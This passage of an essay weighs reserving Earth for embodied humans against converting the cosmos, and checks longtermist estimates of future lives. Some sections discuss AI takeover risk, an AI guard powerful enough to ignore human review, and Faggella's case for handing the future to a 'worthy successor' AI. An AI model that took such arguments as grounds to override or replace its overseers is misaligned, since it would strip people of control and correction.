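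His estimates also stop after three years. For the far future, the relevant figure is the total chance of a takeover over all the years in which somebody could still build an uncontrolled superintelligence. That total could be much higher than 15 percent if the danger continues, or only a little higher if people learn within a few decades how to build superintelligence safely.

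## Should Earth be set aside for embodied humans?

If people keep control of AI and can decide what happens to Earth and everything beyond it, they should probably set Earth aside for embodied humans and other Earth life, at least for the first several thousand years. A reserve would use almost none of the affectable universe, and people could still change their minds later, whereas converting Earth to some other use might be irreversible. Making a reserve last is harder than justifying one, because something has to guard Earth for a very long time without ending up in charge of it.

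### The Earth-Cosmos Binary

Baum and Owe begin by imagining a genie that will grant humanity one wish. The genie can do anything physics allows, including rearranging planets into Dyson swarms, but it can't do moral reasoning, so humanity can't just ask it to do what is right. Humanity could wish for "radical optimization", which means rearranging matter to produce as much as possible of something valuable, such as happiness or a mixture of happiness and biodiversity. For example, the genie might turn a planet into one enormous, happy mind.

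Evolution shaped human bodies to survive and reproduce, so they are very unlikely to also be the best use of the same atoms for producing happiness. A genie told to maximize happiness might start by replacing people. This leads Baum and Owe to ask the "Difficult Question" of whether people should, if they could, replace humanity with something superior in every morally relevant respect, even though every human would die. They ask the same about all life on Earth, since someone who cared only about whales would face the same dilemma.

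Their proposal, the Earth-Cosmos Binary, is to preserve Earth and its surroundings for existing life and radically optimize everything else within reach. It leaves open where to put the boundary, what to optimize the rest of the cosmos for, and what to do inside the reserve. In *Publications*, Baum calls the version he published alone in 2026 "a rough proposal".

The table compares three boundaries, assuming 100 billion stars in each of the 20 billion galaxies within reach.

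| Boundary | Share of the affectable universe | What residents would still need from outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Earth and the sunlight that reaches it | 2 × 10^−31 | Uninterrupted light, and no dangerous industry nearby |
| The Solar System | 5 × 10^−22 | Restraint from anything that arrives from other stars |
| The Milky Way | 5 × 10^−11 | Very little for millions of years, because the nearest large galaxy is 2.5 million light years away |

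The largest reserve is the safest from outsiders but the hardest to police, because someone in any of its 100 billion star systems could build a dangerous machine. The Solar System looks like the best of the three because it includes the Sun, which Earth needs, and is small enough to watch.

### Is it a fair compromise?

Baum and Owe argue mainly that the binary gives people on both sides most of what they want. Those who want to preserve Earth life give up the chance to spread it across the galaxies, and those who want to optimize the cosmos give up a tiny fraction of what they could optimize.

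This argument should appeal to anyone who thinks in proportions, but it won't persuade a strict maximizer. Suppose machines made from the Solar System would contain a million times as much value as the living Earth and have a 90 percent chance of working as intended. Converting the Solar System would then create 900,000 Earths' worth of value on average and destroy one Earth's worth, however many other stars there are. Baum and Owe find the case for the binary compelling but concede that they can't definitively reject this objection.

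A strict maximizer still has a good reason to compromise, because people might fight over the decision. In *The Artilect War* (2005), Hugo de Garis predicted that humanity would split over whether to build godlike machines, and that the dispute could end in catastrophic war. If demanding the Solar System raised the chance of losing everything else by more than 1 in 2 billion trillion, the maximizer would expect to lose more than it could gain. This argument is very strong while both sides have power, but much weaker once the maximizers no longer need anyone's agreement, so people who want a reserve should secure it early.

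Other critics object to optimizing anything. They argue that natural processes have value even on lifeless worlds, and that it is arrogant to impose Earth's values on other planets. Baum and Owe reply that hardly anyone would think it good to turn Earth into another dead planet, so it seems good to turn dead planets into Earths. This reply supports spreading life better than it supports covering the galaxies with machines that produce pleasure. GCRI's *Greening the Universe* summarizes Owe's vision of a universe full of flourishing ecosystems that descend from Earth's but evolve in their own directions. In such a universe, living bodies could have a future far beyond the reserve.

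Lo Sapio (2026), in *Positive Cosmic Redundancy Principle*, argues that expansion into space is legitimate only if it strengthens people's obligations to Earth, a condition that would apply to any of these plans.

Baum and Owe also suggest that the binary might be the best possible arrangement and not just a compromise. Preservation could be worth more than optimization on Earth, which has a biosphere, and less everywhere else. This is possible, but preservation would have to be very valuable. In the example with the million-fold gain, Earth being the original would have to be worth about 900,000 times as much as everything else good about it.

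Another option is for optimized beings to live among humans, help them with their problems and perhaps enjoy their company. Baum and Owe doubt that this would work, because Earth would no longer be preserved in any meaningful sense. Beings that liked having humans as pets would probably like an intact Earth even more.

Their variants change the shape of the plan:

- In one, the optimizers discover better values as they spread outwards. They leave the regions they have already optimized alone and apply the new values only further out, which produces rings around Earth. Each generation of successors gets the same protection from replacement that humans got.
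- In another, different moral groups each optimize their own slice of the cosmos, so they never have to agree on a single goal.
- A third, "Indigenous Cosmic Cheese", leaves holes around any inhabited planets that explorers find.

Slices would avoid many quarrels, but a reader commenting on *Sanctuary for Humans* pointed out that if 0.1 percent of people wanted to do something that 95 percent find abhorrent, such as torturing copies of a hated politician, they could do it in their own slice. The plan would still require people to agree on some laws that apply everywhere.

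### Earlier versions of the idea

Science fiction writers and roboticists described versions of the reserve before philosophers did. Egan's *Diaspora* left Earth to biological people, and a year later the roboticist Hans Moravec forecast a similar division in *Robot* (1998). Moravec wrote that "the garden of earthly delights will be reserved for the meek", according to passages Jim Fehlinger copied from the book in *Re: Disquieting transhumanism* (2001). People who wanted superhuman abilities, whom Moravec called "Exes" (short for ex-humans), would have to leave Earth.

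Charles Cockell and Gerda Horneck proposed "planetary parks" in 2004 to protect parts of Mars and other worlds in their original state after people settled there. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considered a far larger reserve. He imagined keeping the Milky Way for humans and other Earth life while converting nearly all the rest of the accessible universe into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Hedonists would give up only one of 20 billion galaxies, and humanity would still have room for an enormous civilization.

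*Sanctuary for Humans* makes a different argument, that guaranteeing all living humans a refuge would let them discuss the other 2 × 10^21 stars with less fear. The post compares the present situation to reasoning with a gun pointed at your head. Anyone who fears that a theory of value will be used to justify killing them has a strong motive to reject it, whether or not it is true. Other people might embrace a future without humans too eagerly, which makes everyone else more defensive.

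The psychology is plausible, but the guarantee would calm people only if they believed it, and they won't believe a promise from someone who would profit by breaking it. Safety could also introduce a new bias by making people careless. Residents who knew that nothing beyond the Solar System could affect them might approve a plan that filled the galaxies with miserable minds.

### Should successors replace people altogether?

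In *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), the philosopher Derek Shiller argues that people have a strong moral reason to give future generations a much better world if the sacrifice is comparatively small. He concludes that if artificial beings could have far better lives than humans, people should make room for them, even if humans go extinct as a result. *Sanctuary for Humans* mentions that a digital future could be thousands or millions of times better than a biological one if virtual lives are as good as physical ones and need far fewer resources, and if more good lives make the universe better.

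Dan Faggella, who runs an AI research and publishing firm, favours handing the future to a "worthy successor". Sutner's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* quotes him defining this as an entity with more capability, intelligence and ability to survive than all of humanity, and therefore more moral value. Faggella expects humanity to fade out soon after machines reach human-level general intelligence. He doubts that people will have much control over this but hopes they can arrange "a nice way of bowing out".

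He assumes too much in his definition. An AI could be brilliant and almost indestructible without experiencing anything, and it isn't obvious that such a system would have any moral value of its own. Even if his forecast is correct, it doesn't show that people ought to give up Earth when they have a choice.

One argument against replacement is based on the claims of people who already exist. Killing someone wrongs her even if a thousand happier people take her place. But this argument applies only to replacement by killing, and humanity could also end because everybody freely stopped having children. Many people want grandchildren, though, or want their language, religion or city to continue, so in practice ending humanity would require either forcing them to give that up or waiting until nobody wanted it.

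A second argument draws on *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011), in which the philosopher G. A. Cohen argues that people have reason to keep particular valuable things that exist, even when they could replace them with something somewhat better. Parents, for example, don't wish to exchange their daughter for a cleverer one. If he is right, anyone who values humanity only for the happiness it contains, and would replace it with something that could contain more, has misunderstood what it means to value something. Cohen's view still allows for exceptions when enough is at stake, so someone could love a particular forest and still cut it down to save a city.

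The argument from uncertainty is the most persuasive. If successors turned out to have no experiences, replacing humanity would destroy everything of value on Earth and put nothing of value in its place. Computer scientists can't yet test for consciousness, and philosophers may never agree on how to. Optimization could also fail because an AI pursues the wrong thing. Baum and Owe mention an AI that is supposed to maximize happiness but fills the cosmos with smiley faces instead. With a reserve, Earth would survive such a mistake, provided that whatever went wrong stayed outside the boundary.

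The example with 900,000 Earths leaves out the option of waiting, even if, as strict maximizers may answer, it already includes a 10 percent chance of failure. People who keep Earth for 10,000 years can spend that time learning whether machines are conscious, and can still convert it afterwards. Optimizers can start elsewhere in the meantime, so even someone who favours replacement should want Earth to be among the last places converted.

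### The dispute over the Sun

The Sun contains nearly all the matter within four light years of Earth and sends almost all its light into empty space. In an online debate about what a very advanced civilization would do with the Sun, one side expected machines to take it apart within 10,000 years and use it for fuel and computers. Earth would get an artificial light that looked the same.

Lifting the Sun's material out of its own gravity would take at least as much energy as the Sun emits in 20 million years. To finish in 10,000 years, the machines would need about 2,000 times the Sun's present power. Fusing less than a thousandth of the Sun's hydrogen could supply that energy, but getting rid of the waste heat that quickly might be impossible. The moral disagreement would remain even if the project took a hundred million years.

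A replacement light would need astonishingly little fuel. Earth receives 1.7 × 10^17 watts of sunlight, and fusing a kilogram of hydrogen releases about 6.3 × 10^14 joules. Lighting Earth as brightly as today for 5 billion years would therefore take

(1.7 × 10^17 watts × 1.6 × 10^17 seconds) ÷ 6.3 × 10^14 joules per kilogram ≈ 4 × 10^19 kilograms,

or about a twentieth of the mass of Ceres, if no energy were wasted. The Sun burns that much hydrogen every two to three years.

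People who favour replacing the Sun think keeping it would be sentimental, like preferring candles to light bulbs. They point out that the public has opposed many things that turned out to be useful, such as dense housing. They also argue that people can want a body without wanting the Sun. Most people on a future Earth might be there because they didn't want to be uploaded, and might be glad to have vastly more energy. In that case, supporters argue, a nostalgic minority shouldn't keep the rest poor.

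Their opponents reply that people wanted light bulbs as soon as they saw them, while most people alive today would probably never agree to lose the Sun. They add that digital minds can move to another star and use that, but embodied people can't easily leave, so embodied people's wishes about the Sun should count for more. One opponent also objected to destroying Earth to expand faster, comparing it to cutting down the world's oldest tree for a tiny improvement in public health.

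Some supporters of dismantling argue that they are the real environmentalists, since a civilization could put the Sun's material back but can never recover hydrogen that has burned. They are right that waiting loses hydrogen, but the loss is too slow to make the decision urgent. The Sun burns about 1 part in 70 billion of its hydrogen each year, so waiting 10,000 years before deciding would lose about 1 part in 7 million.

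The other loss comes from distant galaxies moving out of reach. One participant proposed dividing the universe equally among everyone alive and letting those who want delay make up the loss from their own shares. Suppose, at the extreme, that leaving the Sun alone delayed all expansion. Each year of delay would lose three or four galaxies out of 20 billion, or about one and a half of 8 billion equal shares. Fifteen people could cover that by each giving up a tenth of their share. Covering 10,000 years would take about 150,000 people, fewer than the number of Amish alive today.

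So Earth's residents may reasonably refuse, and their refusal does little harm to anyone else. If they wanted to sell the Sun, a buyer could offer them far more energy and material than Earth has ever had. Using artificial light to replace sunlight would also remove the main natural threat to life on Earth, because the artificial light need never brighten as the Sun will.

But nobody can sell their share of the Sun without affecting their neighbours' daylight. If a majority could approve the sale, the minority would lose something they had refused to sell, and their descendants would have no say. Any sale should therefore need nearly unanimous consent.

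Residents also have a practical reason to refuse. Unlike the Sun, an artificial light would depend on maintenance and goodwill, and whoever controlled it would control Earth. Residents who did sell the Sun would be sensible to insist on owning the light, keeping spares, and testing it for a thousand years before anyone altered the Sun. They may find it easier to accept the removal of some of the Sun's mass, which would slow its brightening and keep Earth habitable for longer while leaving a real star in the sky.

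### Who would guard the reserve?

Moravec thought hardest about enforcement. In an earlier essay, *The Age of Robots*, he imagined humans living comfortably on taxes paid by fully automated companies. Only humans could vote. Programmers would build the law into the companies' software, so that the companies would have no desire to break it. "Police" clauses would make law-abiding companies act together against any outlaw by refusing it services or using force, and these clauses could be extended to defend the planet against threats from space. Antitrust rules would split up companies that grew too large.

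He also explained how this could fail. In an article excerpted by Elon University, Moravec imagined a bankrupt company leaving its research division running unsupervised in space. The division would become "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife" and plunder the materials around it. In *Robot*, Exes are free of mandatory laws from the start, and those that fail to keep up with their neighbours get eaten. He concluded that "the genteel earthling lifestyle cannot last forever", because something would eventually come back and do harm.

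Baum and Owe's genie avoids this problem by acting everywhere on a single wish, which could include a permanent rule about Earth. Without that coordination, a reserve surrounded by competing powers would depend on each of them expecting the others to punish a violation, and one undeterred attacker would be enough to destroy Earth. It would be safest to build the rule and the means of enforcing it into every self-copying machine before it leaves the Solar System, because adding them later would mean chasing machines that might be travelling at close to the speed of light.

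To reserve Earth for embodied humans, the rule also has to explicitly protect the physical planet and the bodies on it. Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec* includes an extract in which a bubble of computing machinery expands through space and records everything it absorbs. Whole biospheres continue inside it as simulations, and the creatures in them never notice. An AI guard told only to keep residents' experience unchanged could do the same to Earth.

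Any effective guard would probably have to be an AI, since people alone couldn't track fast machines throughout the Solar System. People would then have to decide how much authority to give it. AI leaders argued publicly about a broader version of this question in November 2026. Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* relays an Axios report that some Anthropic employees believed humans will and should safely hand over some authority to superintelligent AI. Anthropic disputed the report's portrayal.

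The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* reports that Meta's Alexandr Wang had rejected a "handover" of society to AI, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman had said curing cancer in exchange for all control over the future would be "a terrible sales pitch". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. In February he had said that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* quotes his reply that AI governing the world is different from AI doing a particular job, such as driving a car or designing a drug.

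The distinction is useful for a reserve. Steering solar collectors so that they don't shade Earth is a job, while deciding whether residents may redraw the boundary is government, which residents can keep for themselves. Some duties fall in between. A guard may have only seconds to decide whether an approaching object is an attack or a family coming home, too little time for a vote. Residents could set the rules for such cases in advance, review each decision afterwards and replace the guard if it abused its power. But a guard strong enough to stop a superintelligent attacker is also strong enough to ignore the review. Votes and committees can't remove that risk, so the reserve's safety would depend mainly on whether its builders had given the guard the right goals.

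### Leaving, changing and binding later generations

A reserve needs one rule for outsiders, who mustn't take Earth, and another for residents, who might want to leave it or turn it into something else. The rule for outsiders can be strict, since they would give up very little by following it. The rule for residents is harder to justify, because most of them would be born there and would never have agreed to it.

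Residents should be free to move to a space habitat or upload, because a reserve they couldn't leave would be a prison, however pleasant. This holds even though the reserve could slowly empty if births didn't make up for departures. Letting people return is riskier, since someone who had become superintelligent could overwhelm a planet of ordinary humans, perhaps without meaning to. The reserve could reasonably require returning residents to have bodies and minds that its other residents could live alongside.

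Moravec would have banished anyone who wanted to become more than human. That seems too harsh for small changes. A woman who wants a better memory shouldn't have to leave her family and her planet. But if the reserve allowed every small change, its residents could gradually become something that no longer needed a biosphere and lose interest in keeping one. A limit on power over other people would address the danger more directly than a definition of "human" and leave residents free to alter their health, appearance and lifespan.

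Later generations might also want to abolish the reserve. Suppose each generation had a 1 percent chance of voting to do so. Over 10,000 years, or about 333 generations, the reserve would have only a 3.5 percent chance of surviving. If abolition required three generations in a row to vote for it, and their votes were independent, the chance of abolition would fall to about 1 in 3,000. Real votes wouldn't be independent, since children learn from their parents and a change in values can last for centuries. Requiring three votes would still keep people from destroying Earth out of a passing enthusiasm, while allowing them to act on a settled view held for a hundred years.

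A rule that nobody could ever change would protect Earth better, but it would give people in 2100 authority over people in the year one million. If the residents' descendants all wanted to leave, it is hard to see whom the rule would protect. Even then, there would be a case for leaving the planet alone. L. A. Holt argued in 2021 that a civilization able to cut all ties with Earth should still preserve its biosphere, partly because the biosphere has great value in itself. Other species would go on living there, and anyone who later wanted to live in a physical body could do so there too.

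## How many future minds would be embodied humans on Earth?

If civilisation builds conscious digital minds in large numbers, embodied humans on Earth will probably be a tiny share of all future minds. Even so, far more humans could live on Earth in the future than have lived so far. If Earth were kept as a reserve for 10 billion people at a time for a billion years, and each person lived for a century, about 10^17 people would live there. That is a million times the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived.

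### Duration times carrying capacity

In *How many lives does the future hold?*, Newberry (2021) multiplies how long civilisation might last by how many lives it could support each century. He counts in "human-life-equivalents", so a digital mind whose life is comparable to a human's counts as one.

He assumes that a civilisation that never leaves Earth would last 1 million years, based partly on how long other mammal species last, and would have a steady population of 11 billion. Over 10,000 centuries, that comes to about 10^14 lives.

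Sunlight limits how many people the Solar System can support. The Sun emits about 2 billion times as much light as Earth receives, so Newberry multiplies Earth's population by 2 billion and gets about 2 × 10^19 people. Civilisation could last from 1 million years to the 5 billion that the Sun has left, and he takes the midpoint, about 2.5 billion. For the Milky Way, he takes the midpoint between 2.5 billion years and the end of star formation in about 10 trillion years. He then halves the result to allow for vacuum collapse, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that nothing could survive. Settling other galaxies would add stars without extending this duration.

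For digital lives, he assumes that a mind could run on about 20 watts, as a brain does, and that 1 percent of the available light would power these minds. The table gives his results, rounded to powers of ten.

| How far civilisation spreads | Biological lives per century | Total biological lives | Digital lives per century | Total digital lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth only | 10^10 | 10^14 | 10^14 | 10^18 |
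| Solar System | 10^19 | 10^27 | 10^23 | 10^30 |
| Milky Way | 10^25 | 10^36 | 10^34 | 10^45 |
| Affectable universe | 10^35 | 10^45 | 10^44 | 10^54 |

Alongside these digital minds, 10 billion embodied people on Earth would be about 1 in 10,000 of all minds if civilisation stayed on Earth, 1 in 10 trillion if digital minds filled the Solar System, and 1 in 10^24 if they filled the galaxy.

Bostrom calculated in *Superintelligence* that the future could hold at least 10^35 human lives, or 10^58 if computers can run minds. These figures describe what is physically possible, not what is likely. The first is also deliberately low, because it assumes only a billion lives per star each century. Newberry estimates that the expected number of future lives, the average over all scenarios weighted by their probability, is around 10^30.

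### Checking the arithmetic

Newberry also works out the total for an "extremely conservative reader" who gives the Solar System a 1 in 10,000 chance and anything larger no chance at all. This reader expects a trillionth of future resources to go to digital minds, which use resources a billion times as efficiently as people do. The printed answer is 10^28 lives, but the stated method gives

0.0001 × 10^27 = 10^23,

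and the digital minds add only a thousandth to that. The printed figure can't be right, since even a reader who was certain that people would fill the Solar System would get only 10^27.

His text and footnote also give different figures for how many digital minds Earth could support. In the text, he divides 1 percent of 1,730 terawatts by 20 watts per mind, which gives about 900 billion minds. In the footnote, he divides 1 percent of 170,000 terawatts by 12 watts, which gives the 140 trillion he prints. The footnote's figure for sunlight is correct, and the 1,730 terawatts in the text is already 1 percent of what reaches Earth, so he seems to have taken 1 percent twice. With the correct sunlight figure and 20 watts per mind, the answer is about 85 trillion, which is still close to 10^14.

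Newberry's biggest slip is in the Milky Way's biological population. Multiplying 2 × 10^19 people by 100 billion stars gives 2 × 10^30, but he prints 10^25, so the total should be nearer 10^41 lives than 10^36. He also gives the galaxy-wide duration as both 2.5 trillion and 50 trillion years, and the number of reachable galaxies as both 4 billion and 8 billion, though his method implies 10 billion.

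None of this changes his main conclusion that the expected future is vast. Dividing his printed figure for the sceptical reader by 100,000 still leaves a trillion times as many lives as there have been so far. But the Milky Way error affects how digital minds compare with embodied ones. The printed figures for the galaxy suggest that digital minds are a billion times as efficient, which is the value in the sceptical reader's inputs. The corrected figures suggest they are about 10,000 times as efficient, the same as for Earth and the Solar System.

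### How much less energy would a digital mind need?

Even the figure of 10,000 doesn't compare biological humans and digital minds on equal terms. Newberry assumes that biological humans can use all the sunlight and digital minds only 1 percent of it. But he also gives each biological person an equal share of the sunlight that reaches Earth, about 15 million watts, most of which now falls on oceans, deserts and forests.

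A body needs far less than that. At 2 kilowatts per person, enough for factory-made food, the Sun's whole output could feed about 2 × 10^23 embodied people. Newberry's digital population is the same size but uses only 1 percent of that output, at 20 watts per mind. A digital mind would therefore need about a hundredth of the energy that an embodied person does, or about a thousandth if people in space used 20 kilowatts each, which is roughly what Turyshev estimates for Martian settlers who make all their own equipment.

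The more energy-efficient digital minds are, the more easily they could become the majority. If they are a billion times as efficient as embodied people, they become the majority once they receive about a billionth of the energy that both groups use. If they are 100 times as efficient, they need about 1 percent. In that case, a civilisation whose members mostly wanted bodies could keep an embodied majority by limiting digital minds to less than 1 percent of the energy, which is a much less extreme rule than banning them.

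Better computers would make this harder. The 20-watt figure is a guess based on the brain, and a mind designed from scratch might need less. But an upload running on 2025 hardware would use at least 4 million watts, far more than a body does.

### The likely outcome and the average outcome

Suppose someone gives a 90 percent chance to an Earth-bound future with 10^14 lives, 9.99 percent to a Solar System full of living people with 10^27, and 0.01 percent to a digital Milky Way with 10^45. These probabilities are only an illustration. The median is 10^14 lives, because the Earth-bound future alone has more than half of the probability. The expected number is

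0.9 × 10^14 + 0.0999 × 10^27 + 0.0001 × 10^45 ≈ 10^41.

The third term is so large that the other two barely affect the total. If the chance of a digital Milky Way fell to one in a trillion, the expected number would still be 10^33.

The same beliefs also give two very different answers for the share of minds that will be embodied humans on Earth, depending on how the share is calculated. Averaging the share across the three futures gives 90 percent, because there is a 90 percent chance that everyone is an embodied human on Earth. The alternative is to divide the expected number of embodied humans on Earth by the expected number of minds. If Earth also keeps 10 billion people for a billion years in the two larger futures, the expected number of embodied lives on Earth is about 10^16, and the share is 1 in 10^25.

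The first answer is more useful for predicting what will probably happen, while the second matters to somebody who wants to help as many minds as possible and doesn't mind if the effort will almost certainly make no difference.

About 99 percent of the 10^16 embodied lives on Earth in this example occur in the two futures where civilisation spreads into space. Those two futures together are a ninth as likely as the Earth-bound one, but people stay on Earth a thousand times as long in them. Someone who wants as many embodied people as possible to live on Earth may therefore have good reason to want civilisation to spread into space, as long as it leaves Earth alone.

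### How longtermists use the totals

Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue in *The case for strong longtermism* that in the most important decisions people face today, effects on the far future matter most. They take most of their population figures from Newberry and use the expected number of future people rather than the median. A 50 percent chance that nobody lives in the future only halves the expected number, but a 1 percent chance of a trillion people per century for 100 million years makes the expected Earth-bound total 100 times larger.

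They think any reasonable estimate of the number of future lives is at least 10^24. The corrected total for Newberry's sceptical reader, 10^23, is a tenth of that, so by their standard the reader's beliefs are unreasonable. The difference matters little to their argument, because they also test it with 10^18 and 10^14 lives.

"The Case for Strong Longtermism" estimates that spending $1 billion carefully on AI safety would lower the chance of a catastrophe by at least 1 in 100,000. Each $100 would then do as much good as saving a trillion lives on the paper's main estimate of the number of future lives, and 100 lives on its lowest estimate, 10^14. Spending $100 on mosquito nets saves about 0.025 lives from malaria. The value of searching for large asteroids depends more on the number of future lives being large. On the lowest estimate, $100 spent on the search saves only 0.00003 of a life,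 far less than the same amount spent on nets.

Some longtermists go further and argue that digital minds are most of what matters. Computers can run in many places where bodies can't live, so nearly all the minds we should expect in the future are digital. The designers of digital minds could also give them much better lives than evolution gave people. Anyone who accepts this argument should care a great deal about how people and AI systems treat digital minds. The argument is a weak reason to take Earth from its residents, though, because Earth receives less than one two-billionth of the Sun's light.

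### Lasting risk and falling birth rates

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, objects that these totals leave out the chance of dying out along the way. If N people live in each century and the risk of extinction is r per century, the expected number of future lives over a long period is about

N × (1 − r) ÷ r.

Thorstad recalculates the biological totals for different levels of risk. At a risk of 20 percent per century, the total is only four centuries' worth of people.

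| How far civilisation spreads | Original total | Risk of 20% a century | Risk of 1% | Risk of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth only | 10^14 | 4 × 10^10 | 10^12 | 10^13 |
| Solar System | 10^27 | 4 × 10^19 | 10^21 | 10^22 |
| Milky Way | 10^36 | 4 × 10^25 | 10^27 | 10^28 |

The numbers in the lower two rows are too high, as Thorstad points out, because they are calculated as if people filled the Solar System or the galaxy from the start. If filling the Solar System took 10,000 years, a civilisation facing a 20 percent risk each century would have only a 1 in 5 billion chance of lasting that long. The expected number of people living elsewhere in the Solar System would then drop from 4 × 10^19 to about 8 billion.

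Longtermists can reply that the risk may be high now but fall later, which is called the Time of Perils hypothesis. Thorstad is sceptical, partly because every generation would have to make sacrifices for people it will never meet. For humanity to have an even chance of lasting a million years, the risk would have to average less than about 1 in 14,000 per century. But his lowest figures hold only if we are nearly certain that the risk will stay high. With just a 1 percent chance that it soon falls to almost nothing, the expected number for the Solar System is back to about 10^25.

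Thorstad also objects that carrying capacity is a measure of how many people could live somewhere, not how many would. Women now have about 2.3 children on average, down from more than 5 in 1965. He cites a projection by the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which the average settles at 1.66. In that case, only 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born, even if no catastrophe wipes out humanity. Newberry's Earth-bound total is about 4,000 times larger.

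Communities with large families could eventually outnumber everyone else and make the population grow again. Thorstad argues against this because birth rates are falling even in those communities, children only partly copy their parents' family size, and customs could change over the many centuries a takeover would need. These are good reasons to doubt a quick recovery, but they are weaker over 10,000 years, because the population could recover if even one community kept having large families and most of its children stayed in it.

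Thorstad accepts that digital populations may behave differently, since designers could program them to value expansion. In that case, falling birth rates would shrink only the embodied population, making its share of future minds even smaller.

### Can anyone today change the outcome?

A huge future population matters little for today's decisions if the effects of those decisions fade. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney studies "exogenous nullifying events", later events that erase the difference an action made. For example, a treaty to protect Earth would stop making a difference if an AI takeover ended it, or after the point when people would have signed the same treaty anyway.

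The chance that an effect lasts shrinks over time, like the chance of surviving a constant yearly risk. If each year carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of an event that nullified the treaty's effect, the treaty would have only about a 0.005 percent chance of still making a difference after 100,000 years.

Tarsney compares spending $1 million on public health, which gives people about 10,000 extra years of healthy life in total, with spending it on preventing human extinction. He makes assumptions unfavorable to preventing extinction, including that the money raises humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years by only 2 in 100 trillion. The result depends on how often "nullifying events" occur, meaning later events that would cancel the benefit of having prevented extinction. If people later settle space at a tenth of the speed of light, with 300 million living around an average star,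 preventing extinction does more good as long as the chance of such an event is below about 1 in 7,400 a year. If people stay on Earth, the chance would have to be below 1 in 83 million a year.

Thorstad thinks the assumed settlement speed is too high. Colonists might spend a thousand years filling one planet before they had a reason to travel five light years to the next. That would slow the expansion to half a percent of the speed of light and tighten the first threshold to about 1 in 69,000.

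Less cautious assumptions strengthen the case for longtermism. If $1 million raised the chance of survival by 1 in 10 billion and the Solar System supported 100 times as much value as today, preventing extinction would be the better option even without travel to other stars, as long as nullifying events had less than about a 1 in 170 chance of happening each year. Assuming that each star supports 10^25 digital minds (a figure Tarsney takes from Bostrom) instead of 300 million people would strengthen the case even more. He concludes that the case looks strong for anyone who simply maximises expected value, but that it may rest on tiny probabilities of enormous value.

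His argument is about how much influence people have today, so it isn't a reason to lower estimates of how many minds might exist. If he is right, a decision made now probably won't settle how Earth is used in a million years unless something as durable as a stable AI guard enforces it.

### Would there be anyone in the computers?

If computers can't be conscious, there are no digital minds to count. Greaves and MacAskill reply that leading theories in the philosophy of mind allow for digital consciousness, and that it would be overconfident to be nearly certain it's impossible. Giving digital consciousness a 10 percent chance of being possible lowers the expected number of minds in a digital Milky Way only from 10^45 to 10^44.

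This reply works for the expected number of conscious computers but not for the likely outcome. Either all computers of the same kind could support consciousness or, probably, none could, so a 10 percent chance that they can doesn't mean that a tenth of them would be conscious. Someone who is 90 percent sure that computers can't be conscious should expect nearly all human-level minds to be biological, however many computers there are.

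The number of digital minds also depends on their size. Newberry divides the available energy into human-sized lives, but a civilisation might use it to run a few gigantic minds. If a thousand superintelligences used the Sun's entire output while 10 billion people lived on Earth, 99.99999 percent of minds would be embodied humans, but they would do almost none of the thinking. The number of minds would then be a poor guide to power or total welfare.

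### People who will never exist

On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. If humanity died out tomorrow, the 10^45 people who might have lived would never exist, so extinction would not harm them. Greaves and MacAskill accept that this weakens the case for preventing extinction, but reply that a huge population may exist whatever happens, for instance if AI takes over and settles space, and that improving those lives matters even if creating them doesn't.

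People who hold the strictest person-affecting views reject this too. What people do now affects who is born later, so a better future would contain different people, none of them better off than they would otherwise have been. Greaves and MacAskill find such views implausible and note that similar reasoning would remove most of the duty to fight climate change, whose worst effects will fall on people not yet born.

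Person-affecting views hold that nobody is harmed by never existing. If that is right, the chance to create trillions of happy digital minds is no reason to override people who are alive and want to stay on Earth.

### Should tiny probabilities decide?

Greaves and MacAskill describe a choice between saving a thousand lives for certain and taking a one in a trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a thousand times as many lives on average, but it will almost certainly save nobody. Many people would refuse it, and would also refuse to let a 0.01 percent chance of digital minds filling the Milky Way determine their whole view of the future. Greaves and MacAskill call this one of the most plausible ways their argument could fail.

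Their main reply comes from Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, who describe a series of options that starts with a guaranteed benefit. Each later option offers a much larger benefit with a very slightly lower probability. Each step looks like an improvement, but the series ends with a minuscule chance of something enormous. Anyone who rejects the last option must object to one of the steps, and so must say that no increase in the benefit, however large, could make up for a tiny drop in its probability.

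Ignoring all probabilities below some cut-off doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends on the cut-off. In the example with three futures, ignoring anything below 0.1 percent lowers the expected number of lives from 10^41 to 10^26, and ignoring anything below 20 percent lowers it to about 10^14. The result also depends on how finely the possibilities are divided. If the Solar System future were split into a thousand versions, each would have a probability of about 0.01 percent, and the 0.1 percent rule would discard them all, even though their combined probability is 10 percent.

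Greaves and MacAskill add that the probabilities are not always tiny. A 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe is larger than many risks that people sensibly take precautions against, such as the roughly 1 in 1,000,000 risk of dying on a 500-mile drive. They concede that the objection is stronger for a single donor who gives $10,000, whose chance of making the difference is far smaller.

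## Does our own place in history tell us what comes next?

Our place in history may be a clue to the future, but nobody has settled how to interpret it. If 10^27 people are going to live in the Solar System, everyone alive in 2026 is among the first ten-quadrillionth of them. If most future minds run on computers, having a body on Earth is unusual too. Some philosophers and physicists think we are unlikely to be so unusual, and conclude that these vast futures probably won't happen. By contrast, if humanity died out tomorrow, the people alive now would be roughly the last tenth of everyone who ever lived, which is not very unusual.

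### Gott's interval

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. In *A grim reckoning*, Gott (1997) recalls that he had no reason to think he had come at a special moment. He therefore gave himself a 50 percent chance of being in the middle half of the wall's life, in which case it would stand for another 2⅔ to 24 years. It fell 20 years later.

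In 1993 he published a version with 95 percent confidence. Let r be the fraction of something's total lifetime that has already passed. Then

future = past × (1 − r) ÷ r.

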